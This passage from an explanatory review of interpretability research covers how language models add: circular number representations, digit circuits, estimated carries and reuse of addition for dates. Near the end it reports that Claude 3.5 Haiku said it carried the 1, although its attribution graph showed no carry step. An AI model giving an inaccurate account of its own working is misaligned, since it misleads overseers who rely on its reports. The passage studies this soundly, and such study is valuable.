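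The same kind of score, with equal weights on the helix's four periods, is 4 for the answer 95, 1.1 for 94 and 3.8 for 85. A number that is off by ten scores lower than the answer only on the longest period, which may be why most of GPT-J's wrong numbers are off by exactly ten.

A network can represent numbers on circles without using the Clock to add them. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), who named the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found another method. This method takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle, which needs no multiplication. The midpoint isn't at the angle of the sum, but on a circle with period 10, for example, the midpoints of all pairs whose sum ends in 5 lie on one line through the centre. The midpoint of 6 and 9 is at 270°, and that of 2 and 3 is at 90°. Doubling either angle gives 180°, the position of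 5. The network therefore only has to identify the line, which is like finding the right pair of opposite slices in a pizza. Ordinary neurons can do this using absolute values, which are the same for opposite points.

This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoints of 0 and 5, 1 and 6, and 2 and 7 all lie at the centre, although the sums end in 5, 7 and 9. The closer a midpoint is to the centre, the weaker the signal:

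$$\text{logit}(c) \propto \left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\left(w_k(a+b-c)\right)$$

The logit of the right answer should depend on the difference between the two numbers in a Pizza network, but not in a Clock network, because the Clock formula lacks the first factor. Zhong and colleagues found this dependence in a network whose attention weights they had fixed, but not in one with ordinary attention. In the first network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits from a single circle, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. That network got 32.8% of the sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Some networks used several versions of the Pizza method at once.

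A network that uses the Pizza method also ends up with the sum on a circle, but the circle's radius varies with the pair of numbers being added. Finding a helix for $a+b$ in GPT-J therefore doesn't show whether the model used the Clock or the Pizza method. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge this and say that the Clock could be one of several methods in the model.

### One template for both methods

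McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same plan. The plan resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a number's remainders after division by suitable smaller numbers determine the number. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

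McCracken and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers and found that nearly every neuron in the first layer receives an input of the form

$$\cos\frac{2\pi f(a - s_a)}{n} + \cos\frac{2\pi f(b - s_b)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the modulus, $f$ is the neuron's frequency and the shifts $s_a$ and $s_b$ set which numbers it prefers. With $n$ = 66 and $f$ = 11, the wave repeats every six numbers, so the neuron sorts numbers exactly by their remainder after division by 6. With $n$ = 67, it repeats every 6.09 numbers, and the neuron prefers numbers that are roughly six apart. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to one of these sets, and only the right answer belongs to all of them.

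They also calculated how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks $m$ frequencies at random, then the right answer beats every other by at least a share $\delta$ of the highest possible score, with probability $\rho$, as long as

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For $n$ = 113, a margin of 10% and a probability of 90%, this gives six frequencies, close to the five that Nanda and colleagues found. For a modulus of one million, it gives only 13. The number of frequencies in the trained networks also grew with the logarithm of the modulus.

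This plan looks a lot like a bag of heuristics. "The answer is odd" and "the answer is a multiple of 5" give the exact remainders that the theorem would use to find that a sum ends in 5. The result is limited as a model of GPT-J, though, because these networks learned only to add modulo 113, which doesn't require tracking the size of a sum. The rules that Nikankin and colleagues describe differ most from waves in how they handle size.

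### Whether the two accounts conflict

Ameisen and colleagues compared their features with the helix and concluded that they were essentially high- and low-precision versions of the Clock. A feature for sums ending in 5 corresponds to the circle with period 10, and one for sums near 92 corresponds to a coarser signal. But some of their important features respond to numbers that begin with certain digits, such as 9 or 95, and can't be described this way. The numbers up to 999 that begin with 9 are 9, 90 to 99 and 900 to 999, which don't form a repeating pattern. They take this as a sign that the helix is only an approximation. They also say that some of their less important, roughly periodic features might be artefacts of the model storing numbers periodically.

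A rule and a wave often describe the same neuron. Suppose a neuron's input is a wave with period 10 that peaks at 1 for sums ending in 5. At sums ending in 4 or 6, the wave is at 0.81. If the neuron fires above 0.9, it fires only for sums ending in 5, and Nikankin and colleagues would label it a modulo rule. The same holds one step earlier, for a neuron whose input is the total of two waves, one that peaks when the first number ends in 6 and one that peaks when the second ends in 9. The total is 2 for 6+9 and at most 1.81 for any other pair of digits, so a neuron with a threshold of 1.9 would act as a lookup unit for 6+9. With a threshold of 0, it would fire for half of all digit pairs, and it would take many such neurons together to produce an answer. A lookup table and a rotation may therefore differ mainly in how broadly the units fire, and a transcoder's training favours units that fire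 rarely.

The accounts do differ on neurons that respond to a range. One neuron in Llama3-8B fires when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180. If it followed only a wave with period 100, it would respond just as strongly to results from 50 to 80 and from 250 to 280. Only about a third of its strongest prompts would then fit the label, and Nikankin and colleagues required 60%. So this neuron must use more than the period-100 circle, perhaps the helix's line or a wave with a longer period. Kantamneni and Tegmark noticed that the top neurons in Llama3-8B respond in patterns unlike those in GPT-J. They think Llama3.1-8B, whose sums fit the helix less well, probably uses modified algorithms, and they suspect that its gated neurons are the reason.

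The two accounts also differ on whether neurons work together. If each neuron applies its own rule, its output should favour the numbers that fit the rule, and the answer should come from the overlap between rules. If the model adds by rotation, no neuron has to favour the right answer. The outputs of neurons with the same period should lie on one circle, and only their weighted sum should point to the answer's angle. Removing groups of neurons, as Nikankin and colleagues did, can't distinguish the two accounts, because it would impair addition under either one.

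### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama-3.1-8B

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, examined how such neurons combine in Llama-3.1-8B. They searched the last position for directions along which swapping the activity between two prompts makes the model give the other prompt's sum. These directions begin to carry the sum at the MLP in layer 18. In that MLP, they found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, whose output vectors lie largely within the space these directions span.

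Setting these 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero reduced it only to 86%. The 28 fall into groups that fire with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with its own period. The model uses the same neurons for hours and dates. On a question about the time of day that requires 18+4, the output vectors on the circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, each scaled by its neuron's activation, add up to a vector at the angle for 22. A rotation should produce this pattern, which is harder to explain with independent rules.

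Some of the same neurons also look like they implement rules. One fires for an even number plus an odd number, and another for two even numbers. When Feucht and colleagues set only these two neurons to zero, probability moved from the right answer to adjacent numbers with the wrong parity, as both accounts predict.

Gated neurons could also do the missing multiplication, since each multiplies two readings of the residual stream. In questions about time and dates, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one number through the gate and the other through the second reading. One of these neurons has a gate that responds when the hour is a multiple of 5, and a second reading that responds when the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1 after division by 5. Their product singles out one combination of inputs, like a lookup feature, and helps to produce an angle together with the other period-5 neurons.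 But for plain sums, all 28 neurons mix both numbers in both readings, so the products are harder to identify.

These results also suggest a different reason for the weaker helix in Llama3.1-8B. Its neurons use periods of 20 and 50, which Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix does not include. The gates may not prevent rotation and could even make it easier.

The evidence is weakest on the size of the sum. When only the 28 neurons in layer 18 were working, the errors were mostly on sums of two large numbers, and Feucht and colleagues think they probably missed neurons with long periods. To steer the model to another sum by changing its position on the circles, they had to make the circles ten times larger, which suggests that later layers also use other information. These results come from one layer of one model, and they warn against assuming that other models use the same mechanism.

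### Periodic patterns are not enough

Other recent work on geometry makes it harder to infer an algorithm from the shape of a representation. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that a model's number vectors can have strong periodic components without clearly separating the corresponding groups of numbers, such as those with different last digits. In models trained from scratch on addition, how numbers are split into tokens determines whether periodic components appear at all. Peaks like those that led Kantamneni and Tegmark to the periods 2, 5 and 10 are therefore much weaker evidence of an algorithm than the patching results. Juan and colleagues found that periodic directions carry much less of the effect in Gemma4-12B-it than in Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that rotation matters far more in some models than in others.

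A regular computation can also be mistaken for an irregular one. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime number seemed to need waves of every frequency, which suggested a different, messier method than the Clock. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they seemed to need so many only because the numbers were listed in their usual order. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For instance, 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵, which is 5. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, since 12 leaves remainder 5 when divided by 7. Ordering the numbers by exponent shows that the network needs only a few frequencies, that its neurons fall into clear groups, and that it multiplies by adding exponents.

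Some of the features that don't fit the helix could have the same kind of hidden regularity. Numbers that begin with 9 have no fixed period on an ordinary number line, but on a logarithmic scale they recur at equal intervals, once for every factor of ten. Leading-digit features could therefore be described as periodic, although a logarithmic scale is useful for multiplication and has no obvious use in addition.

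## Digits and carrying

To find that 36+59 ends in 5, a model needs only the 6 and the 9. But whether a column receives a carry can depend on every digit to its right. In 348+254, the tens digits 4 and 5 add up to 9, so the tens column carries only if the units column does. The units add up to 12, so both columns carry and the answer is 602. If 254 is changed to 251, the units add up to 9, neither column carries, and all three digits of the answer change, giving 599.

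Column addition handles every case with the same two formulas. If $t_i$ is the sum of the digits in column $i$ and $c_i$ is the carry into that column, the answer digit $s_i$ and the next carry are

$$s_i = (t_i + c_i) \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \left\lfloor \frac{t_i + c_i}{10} \right\rfloor$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The formulas work for a carry that passes through twenty columns as well as for one that passes through two.

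Heuristics do not pass carries from digit to digit, but they can still give the right answer for 348+254=602, because the last digit and an estimate within 5 of the sum are enough. The estimate must be that close however long the numbers are, so it can be off by almost 1% for this sum but only about one part in a billion for ten-digit numbers. A model that approximates should therefore make most of its errors where a distant digit decides the answer, unlike a model that carries.

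### One token or several

How a model splits numbers into tokens affects how hard carrying is. Llama 3 writes "602" as a single token, so it has to work out all three digits in one forward pass. Google's Gemma models use one token per digit, so they write the 6 first, although a person adding on paper would work it out last, after any carries from the units and tens. The 0 and 2 that follow are easier, because the 0 depends on only one carry, from the units, and the 2 depends on none.

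Exact addition is still possible in this order because all the digits of both numbers are available at the "=" token, but the model has to work out the whole chain of carries internally before it writes the first digit.

Splitting longer numbers into multi-digit tokens can also put digits from the same column at different positions within their tokens. A tokeniser that cuts numbers into threes from the left turns 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7, but 234567 into 234 and 567. *AI-rithmetic* (2026), a study of errors on long additions, reports that models often misalign the two numbers. These errors often recur at regular intervals as the numbers get longer, which tokenisation may explain.

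### Neuron groups for units, tens and hundreds

Llama 3 8B doesn't have to split 348 into its digits, although Levy and Geva could read the separate digits from its activity. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) tested whether the model also adds digit by digit. They gave it 1,000 additions of three-digit numbers with no carrying, each preceded by one worked example. For each column, they grouped the sums by the two digits to be added there. In the units column, for example, 157+431, 237+361 and 767+211 are in the same group because each adds 7 and 1.

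Then they gave every neuron a Fisher score for each column. The score is high if the neuron's activation is similar within each group of sums and different between groups. Neurons with a high score for the units column make up the units circuit, and the tens and hundreds circuits are defined the same way. On average, the circuits include about 60% of the neurons in a layer, and few neurons belong to more than one circuit.

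To test what the circuits do, Baeumel and colleagues swapped their activity between prompts. Suppose the model is working on 347+231, which is 578, and the units circuit receives its activity from 261+512, which is 773. If the circuit controls only the units digit, the answer should become 573. The researchers did this in layers 15 or 16 to 24, on 200 pairs of sums per condition, again without carries. These are the results for Llama 3 8B when the second number differed between the two prompts:

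| Circuit swapped | Answers that changed as predicted | Rise in the predicted answer's probability (points) | Fall in the original answer's probability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 51% | 30.9 | 78.9 |
| Tens | 33% | 22.8 | 57.3 |
| Hundreds | 68.5% | 45.6 | 77.0 |

The predicted answer gained far more than any other mixture of the two answers' digits, which is good evidence that the model can change one digit without changing the others. The largest side effect was in the units swap, where the answer with both the tens and units digits replaced gained 10.6 points. The swaps also disrupted the calculation, because in each row about 25 to 30 points of probability went to numbers that are not a mixture of the two answers' digits. The researchers report the best of several score thresholds for each circuit, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic. OLMo 2 7B gave similar results,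 with 44% to 54% of answers changing as predicted, but in Llama 3 70B the share was only 15% to 33.5%.

Only about a third of additions with three-digit answers involve no carry, so these tests leave out most sums. Baeumel and colleagues therefore also tested swaps from sums with a carry. In 347+231 = 578, they swapped in the units activity from 347+415 = 762, where the units add up to 12. The answer would become 582 if the units circuit also passed on the carry, and 572 if it set only the units digit. The answer without the carry gained much more probability. The same happened with carries from the tens to the hundreds.

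The researchers infer that a separate mechanism handles carries. That is plausible, but the way they selected the neurons made this result likely. A neuron that fires only when the units carry would have been inactive on all 1,000 sums used to find the circuits, so it could not have scored highly. The test shows that the neurons that distinguish 7 + 1 from 7 + 2 mostly do not handle carries, but it doesn't show where the carry is or whether the model computes one.

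*Addition in Four Movements*, a 2025 study, trained probes on an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B and could read the carry in each column almost perfectly by layer 19. But probes could also read the sum almost perfectly from the same layer onward, so the carry probes may have computed the carry from the sum and the numbers being added.

### Looking one digit ahead

Carrying is easier to study in models that write one digit at a time, because the first digit shows whether the model predicted a carry. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, compared two such models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, with Llama 3 8B. They trained probes to read all three digits of the answer just before the model starts writing it. The probes succeeded for every digit in Llama 3. In Mistral and Gemma, they read the tens digit moderately well but got at most 24% of the units digits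 right, compared with 10% for guessing.

The researchers concluded that these models look only one column ahead. To choose the hundreds digit, they consider the tens column but ignore whatever might reach it from the units. If $t$ is the sum of the next column and $c_{max}$ is the largest carry that could enter it, the model's guess at the carry is one of

$$\left\lfloor \frac{t}{10} \right\rfloor \quad \text{or} \quad \left\lfloor \frac{t + c_{max}}{10} \right\rfloor$$

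with equal probability. For 348+293 the tens add up to 13, both expressions give 1, and the guess is safe. For 348+254 the tens add up to 9 and the expressions give 0 and 1, so the model should write 5 half of the time.

To test this, the researchers wrote 100 sums for each possible carry pattern and recorded how often the first digit was right:

| Carry pattern | Example | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
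|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231+124 = 355 | 100% | 100% |
| From units to tens only | 236+125 = 361 | 100% | 99% |
| From tens to hundreds | 252+163 = 415 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256+142 = 398 | 71% | 86% |
| Tens add up to 9, carry from units | 246+155 = 401 | 77% | 81% |

Almost all the errors are where the hypothesis predicts. However, a model with no information about the units would get about 50% in the last two rows, and both models do much better, so they must have some. The probes may have missed it because they had to identify the exact units digit, while the carry depends only on whether the units add up to 10 or more.

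Baeumel and colleagues also calculated that the heuristic should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, and they note that this is close to Gemma's 97.1%. The match is partly accidental, because the calculation treats the 19 possible column sums from 0 to 18 as equally common, when 9 is the most common and comes up for 10 of the 100 digit pairs. With that corrected, the heuristic should be right 95% of the time. Gemma does better, as we would expect if it partly takes the units into account.

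With more numbers to add, the carry can be larger and more column sums become ambiguous. In 186+261+198+256, the tens add up to 28. The units could carry anything from 0 to 3, so the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3. (It is 3, and the answer is 901.) The researchers tested sums of 2 to 11 three-digit numbers, with 5,000 problems of each length. The table gives their prediction for the first digit and the share of complete answers that were right when the prompt contained no worked example:

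| Numbers added | Predicted first-digit accuracy | Mistral 7B, whole answer | Gemma 7B, whole answer | Llama 3 8B, whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 93% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 93% | 65% | 66% | 96% |
| 4 | 88% | 42% | 38% | 60% |
| 5 | 83% | 20% | 15% | 26% |
| 6 | 77% | 6% | 2% | 11% |

With one worked example in the prompt, Mistral's and Gemma's accuracy on the first digit followed the prediction fairly closely, although it was lower than predicted for eight or more numbers. But the collapse in accuracy on the whole answer must have other causes too, because the models already struggle to add up a single column. When four numbers are added, Mistral gets the units digit right only 64% of the time and Gemma 58%, even though that digit needs no carry.

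Llama 3 8B made almost no errors on any of the five carry patterns in three-digit sums, but this reliability depends on the answer fitting into one token. In 111,382+111,634 = 223,016, the model reads each number as two tokens and writes "223" first. The 3 in that token depends on a carry that starts in the tens column and passes through the hundreds. Accuracy on that digit dropped sharply for this kind of carry but stayed high when the carry started in the hundreds column. Llama 3 therefore seems to look about one digit past the token it is writing.

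A later experiment in *Modular Arithmetic* is consistent with this. In Gemma 2 9B, which writes numbers one digit at a time, the hundreds circuit fills most of the late layers, the tens circuit is large only in layers 28 to 31, and there is no units circuit. The model seems to prepare the digit it is about to write, check the next column briefly, and leave the rest for later forward passes.

These are small models from 2024 or earlier, and Baeumel and colleagues did not test whether larger ones look further ahead. *AI-rithmetic* suggests that borderline carries were still a problem for the strongest models of 2025. Borderline errors and shifted numbers together account for 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. A borderline error is a carry from a column that adds up to 9, or a missing carry from one that adds up to 10. The errors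 look largely independent. If a model gets each borderline column wrong with probability $p$, its chance of getting $n$ of them right is $(1-p)^n$, so a model with a 2% error rate has an 82% chance of getting ten right.

### Small models that learn to carry

A transformer can learn to carry reliably if it trains on nothing but arithmetic. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer model on five-digit addition, with one token per digit. It trained on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions, so it couldn't rely on memory. The model calculates each answer digit in its own stream. For a middle digit, one attention head adds the two digits in that column modulo 10, as in the modular-addition networks. A second head determines whether the next column to the right adds up to less than 9, exactly 9, or 10 or more, and a third checks whether the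 column to the right of that one carries. Quirke and Barez propose that the MLP then looks up the answer digit in a table with 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 entries, though they did not test this directly.

This model looks two columns ahead. It can add 45+55 but often fails on 445+555, where the carry has to pass through more columns.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, removed this limit in models with two or three layers. Their models label each column 0 if it can't carry, 1 if it must, and U (uncertain) if its digits add up to 9. A U takes the label of the column to its right. For 348+254, the tens column is labeled U and the units column 1, so the tens label becomes 1 and the hundreds digit is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. The method is exact for any number of digits, and it suits a model that reads from left to right because the labels can be combined in that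 order.

The researchers trained 46 models on addition, subtraction or both. Of these, 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million questions. An automated search found the same set of steps in all 27 of these accurate models that could add. To test the carry directly in four models, the researchers swapped activity so that only the deciding carry changed, and this altered only the answer digit that depends on it. In a five-digit model, 48 of 152 components were enough to keep 94% of the original accuracy, while a random set of 48 kept none.

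These results show that the transformer architecture doesn't stop Gemma from carrying, but they don't show that a model trained on general text carries in the same way. Training data is one reason. Early versions of these models also failed on long carries, and the researchers fixed this by making 60% of the training questions hard cases. The longest carries come up in only about 3 of every 10,000 random ten-digit sums, and ordinary text contains few ten-digit sums. A model that looks one digit ahead already gets nearly all short sums right, so further training on text does little to teach it longer carries. The small models also have a vocabulary of 14 tokens and do only one task, while a general model uses the same neurons to predict every kind of text.

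Satariyan (2026) gives the same explanation in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*. A small transformer trained on multiplication developed an explicit representation of the carry when the answer digits had spaces between them, whereas the training data of large models "never forced a systematic carry". Quirke and colleagues do not claim that their findings transfer, and they cite the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku as evidence that large models add differently.

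### Carrying as an estimate

If models trained on text don't follow the chain of carries, they need some other way to guess the carry. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Shape of Addition* that models estimate the carry as a continuous quantity and round down. They studied Qwen3-4B, which writes one digit per token, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers.

Projecting the final layer's activity at the fifth answer digit onto two dimensions gave ten clusters of points, one for each digit the model was about to write. This is expected, since the next step turns this activity directly into a choice of digit. Each cluster also split into three strands, according to whether the carry into the column was 0, 1 or 2. Sums with the same column total before the carry lay along a path that crossed neighbouring clusters. For example, columns that add up to 1 lead to the digit 1, 2 or 3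 depending on the carry, and their points ran through the clusters for those three digits in order.

Along these paths, the points were ordered by a quantity that Wen and colleagues call the carry potential. It is the sum of everything to the right of the column, measured in units of that column. For the hundreds digit of 348+254, the rest of the sum is 48 + 54 = 102, so the potential is 1.02. Rounding down gives the correct carry, 1. For 348+251 the potential is 0.99 and the carry is 0. A noisy estimate could easily confuse the two. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\delta$ is the fractional part of the potential, the chance of an error is

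$$P(\text{error}) = Q\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $Q(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. Errors should be common when the potential is close to a whole number and rare when it is near 0.5 or 1.5. The model's errors followed this pattern. The best fit was a noise level of 0.05, and the curve explained 80% of the variation in the error rate. Of the 705 errors in one test, 93% were off by exactly one. The noise level rose to 0.12 for four numbers and 0.25 for five. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B-IT showed the same pattern.

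This account also explains why Mistral and Gemma 7B do better than chance when the tens add up to 9. The potential in such a sum lies between 0.90 and 1.08, depending on the units, and the noise only partly hides the difference. With a noise level of 0.05 and random units digits, the formula gives about 69% correct when the units carry and 76% when they don't. Mistral got 77% and 71%, and Gemma 81% and 86%. The noise level comes from a different model and a harder task, so the agreement is only suggestive. Still, a model that seems to look one digit ahead may be estimating the rest of the sum, but too roughly for the second digit to have much effect.

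The causal evidence is weaker. In columns whose total ends in 3, Wen and colleagues pushed the activity along the line between the centres of the neighbouring clusters for 4 and 5. In the four example sums they describe, answers near a threshold flipped after a push of 0.1 or 0.3, while answers far from one needed about 0.5. But moving a point from the cluster for 4 towards the cluster for 5 should favour 5 whatever the direction represents. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not located the circuit that calculates the carry.

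They also examined two of the small models that Quirke and colleagues trained only on addition. The one that had not finished training showed the same continuous paths and the same errors near whole numbers. In the fully trained one, the clusters were more separate. The estimate may therefore be a stage on the way to an exact carry, and models trained on general text may not get past it.

### Algorithm, heuristics or both

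Baeumel and colleagues suggest in *Modular Arithmetic* that the heuristics found by Nikankin and colleagues may be fragments of digit circuits. They looked at the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each circuit in layers 15 to 24 of Llama 3 8B. One neuron in the units circuit fires when the result is even, and one in the hundreds circuit fires when the result is between 900 and 999. The researchers describe this as preliminary, and the match is weaker evidence than it seems because whether a number is even depends only on its units digit. A neuron that detects even results will therefore score highly for the units column whether it is part of a digit circuit or just one of a bag of heuristics.

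To form an addition algorithm, the digit circuits must pass carries correctly from one column to the next. Without carries, three circuits that each added their own column correctly would give 592 for 348 + 254 instead of 602. The split into columns is systematic, because each circuit handles its column in the same way whatever the other digits are, and this is more structure than the phrase "bag of heuristics" implies. The evidence suggests that the carry is less systematic. In Mistral, Gemma and Qwen it seems to be an estimate that fails near its thresholds, and in Llama 3 8B it becomes unreliable when it has to cross from one token to the next.

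These models seem to add the columns by a regular method and estimate the carries. Llama 3 8B is the hardest case to judge when each number fits in a single token. It gets sums like 348+254 right almost every time, but it could do this either with an exact carry or by combining a good estimate of the sum's size with the correct last digit.

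## The same machinery in other tasks, and what the model says it does

Most experiments on addition use prompts that contain little besides a sum. Ordinary text rarely spells out an addition, but it often contains a number that depends on two others, such as a total, a date or an end time. Being able to add therefore helps a model predict such text, even when there is no plus sign.

### Sums without a plus sign

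Lindsey and colleagues found such cases when they looked through ordinary passages that activate the 6+9 feature of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In each of these three, the model can predict a 5 by adding a 6 and a 9:

| Text | Hidden sum | Next number |
|---|---|---|
| A table of astronomical measurements | A period starts at minute 6, and earlier ones lasted 38 to 39 minutes | 45 |
| The cost column of a business table | $26,880 plus about $8,970 | $35,820 |
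| A journal citation | Volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960 | 1995 |

The cost column is not exact, since 26,880 + 8,970 is 35,850. The feature probably helps with the thousands, where 26 and almost 9 make 35.

The researchers traced the citation in more detail. It refers to an article in the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, page 837, and the model has to predict the year. If a journal started in 1960 and publishes one volume a year, volume 36 belongs to 1995. The year is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal began, so the numbers being added end in 6 and 9, as in 36+59. The citation doesn't mention 1959 or 1960, so the model has to rely on what it learned about *Polymer* in training.

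The attribution graph for this prediction contains five features that also appear in the graphs for plain sums. It has two other groups of features, one that responds to journals founded around 1960 and one that responds to journals founded in years ending in 0. The model seems to split the founding year into an approximate value and a last digit, as it does with the numbers in a plain sum.

When the researchers replaced the 6+9 feature with one for 9+9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. It presumably stayed in the 1990s because the size estimate was still near 1995, which is closer to 1998 than to 1988. Suppressing the 6+9 feature also changed the prediction. The feature had only a weak direct effect on the output, but it also acted through the features for the sum, and that effect was strong enough.

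This is good evidence that the model uses the same feature to date an article and to add two typed numbers. But the researchers started from passages where the feature fires and traced one citation, so we don't know how often the model adds this way in ordinary text. They also don't explain how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition, or how it finds the numbers to add.

### Using 9 without writing it

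A sum is often only a step towards another result. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the start of a line of code that checks whether two values are equal, "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==". The model correctly continued with 27, so it had to use the sum of 4 and 5 without writing it down.

In the graph, the features for 4+5 have two effects with opposite signs. By default, they favour "9" as the next token. When the context contains cues that the calculation isn't finished, such as the multiplication here, they also activate later features that use the 9 as an intermediate value. Lindsey and colleagues think that features for the type of expression push the model towards one use or the other. They suggest that this could be a general strategy for reusing circuits, but the evidence is a single graph.

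Newer models can also add numbers that they have to recall first. In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that future models would still struggle to combine facts without writing out their reasoning. His test question asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death, which is 92 + 76 = 168. According to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got it right in 128 of 128 attempts without written reasoning. This test measures only the answers, so it is unclear whether the models use the same components as for a typed sum.

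### Six months after August

The evidence of reuse is stronger in Llama-3.1-8B, because Feucht and colleagues moved activity directly from one task to another. They asked the model questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and similar ones about weekdays and 24-hour times.

At the position where it reads a month's name, the model represents the month as a point on a circle, so it could find the month six months after August by rotation. At 30° per month, August is at 240°. Adding 180° for six months gives 420°, which is the same angle as 60°, or February. This would be the Clock algorithm with a period of 12. Alternatively, the model could treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and translate 14 into February. The rotation never produces a 14, and it cannot distinguish a sum of 3 from a sum of 15, since both mean March.

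Feucht and colleagues first looked for the layer that combines the month with the number of months to add. They used the same kind of swap as for plain sums, but along directions that carry the starting month. Swapping the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. These swaps worked more than 95% of the time just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after it, the success rate for months fell by about 80 percentage points, while swaps of the answer began to work. The same happened with weekdays and hours, and the sum of two plain numbers also appears in this MLP.

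They then swapped activity between tasks. Activity from "6+8=" made the model answer a question about months with "February". In layer 18, such swaps from plain sums gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, they did about as well as the model does on ordinary questions. Activity from "six months after August" made the model answer an unrelated sum with 14, and never with the name of a month. Month questions whose sums are 3 and 15 led to different numbers, although the answer to both is March, which is hard to reconcile with rotation around a 12-month circle.

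The swaps into plain sums gave the expected number more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100, such as 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't need to represent the hundreds place for dates because the sums are always small. The periods of the addition neurons would allow this mistake because they all divide 100, which puts 14 and 114 at the same point on every circle.

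The month circle appears at the last position only in layers 22 to 25, after the model has computed the sum. It therefore seems to be part of how the model stores months and prepares its answer, and to play no role in the addition.

The model can also add correctly and still give the wrong month. When the number to add is at most one full cycle, it answers 82% of questions about months correctly, 92% of those about weekdays and 97% of those about hours. Most of its errors occur when the answer passes the end of the cycle, as in two months after December. When it got a question about months wrong, such as twenty months after October (June), copying its activity from that question into a plain sum still produced the correct total, in this case 30, 63% of the time. In these cases the model had the correct total but failed to convert it into the right month. Llama-3.1-8B can't do explicit modular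 arithmetic with 7, 12 or 24, so it probably doesn't get from 14 to February by dividing by 12 and taking the remainder. The study doesn't examine how it makes this conversion.

Feucht and colleagues also trained probes on plain sums to read positions on the base-10 circles, then used the probes to edit the answers to questions about dates. For "four months after March", moving the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. Edits like this shifted the answers as intended, but only when the researchers enlarged the circles tenfold, as they had to for plain sums. Because of this, they call their account "compelling, but incomplete" in Goodfire's post about the study, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*.

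In layer 18, 16 neurons met the researchers' threshold for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these are among the 28 they found for plain sums. Goodfire's explanation is that networks have a limited number of parameters, which encourages training to reuse a mechanism for related tasks. That is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. They also cover only questions that count forwards, so a question such as "what month is four months before July?" might use other components.

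### The claim to have carried the 1

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku "What is 36+59?" and, after it answered "95", asked how it got that. The model replied that it had added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1 and then added the tens (3+5+1=9). Their attribution graph for that "95" contained the same input, lookup and sum features as the graph for the sum on its own, and no carry step.

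In their view, the model learns to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learns to explain from human explanations in its training text, and people do carry the 1 when they add 36 and 59 on paper. It learns to add as training adjusts its weights to improve its predictions, which happened to produce two parallel paths. Nothing in this process requires the explanation to match the computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) goes slightly further and describes the model as seemingly unaware of its own strategy.

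The model's reply describes a correct way to get 95 and would be a good answer to someone who wanted to know why 95 is right. It is inaccurate only as a report of what happened in the forward pass. Even that judgement depends on the graph, which omits part of the computation and could therefore miss a carry. The interventions on 36+59 make it likely that the two paths account for most of the computation, so the explanation is at least seriously incomplete. But this is one reply from one model, so it doesn't show how often models misdescribe their arithmetic.

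The exchange also doesn't rule out that the model has access to its method. It writes the explanation in later forward passes, whose attention heads can read vectors from the positions where the model computed 95. These vectors might contain information about how it did so. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, points out that when an explanation omits a cause, the later computation may never use the information about that cause, or may use it without mentioning it. Researchers can't tell which by reading more explanations.

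### What would count as a true self-report

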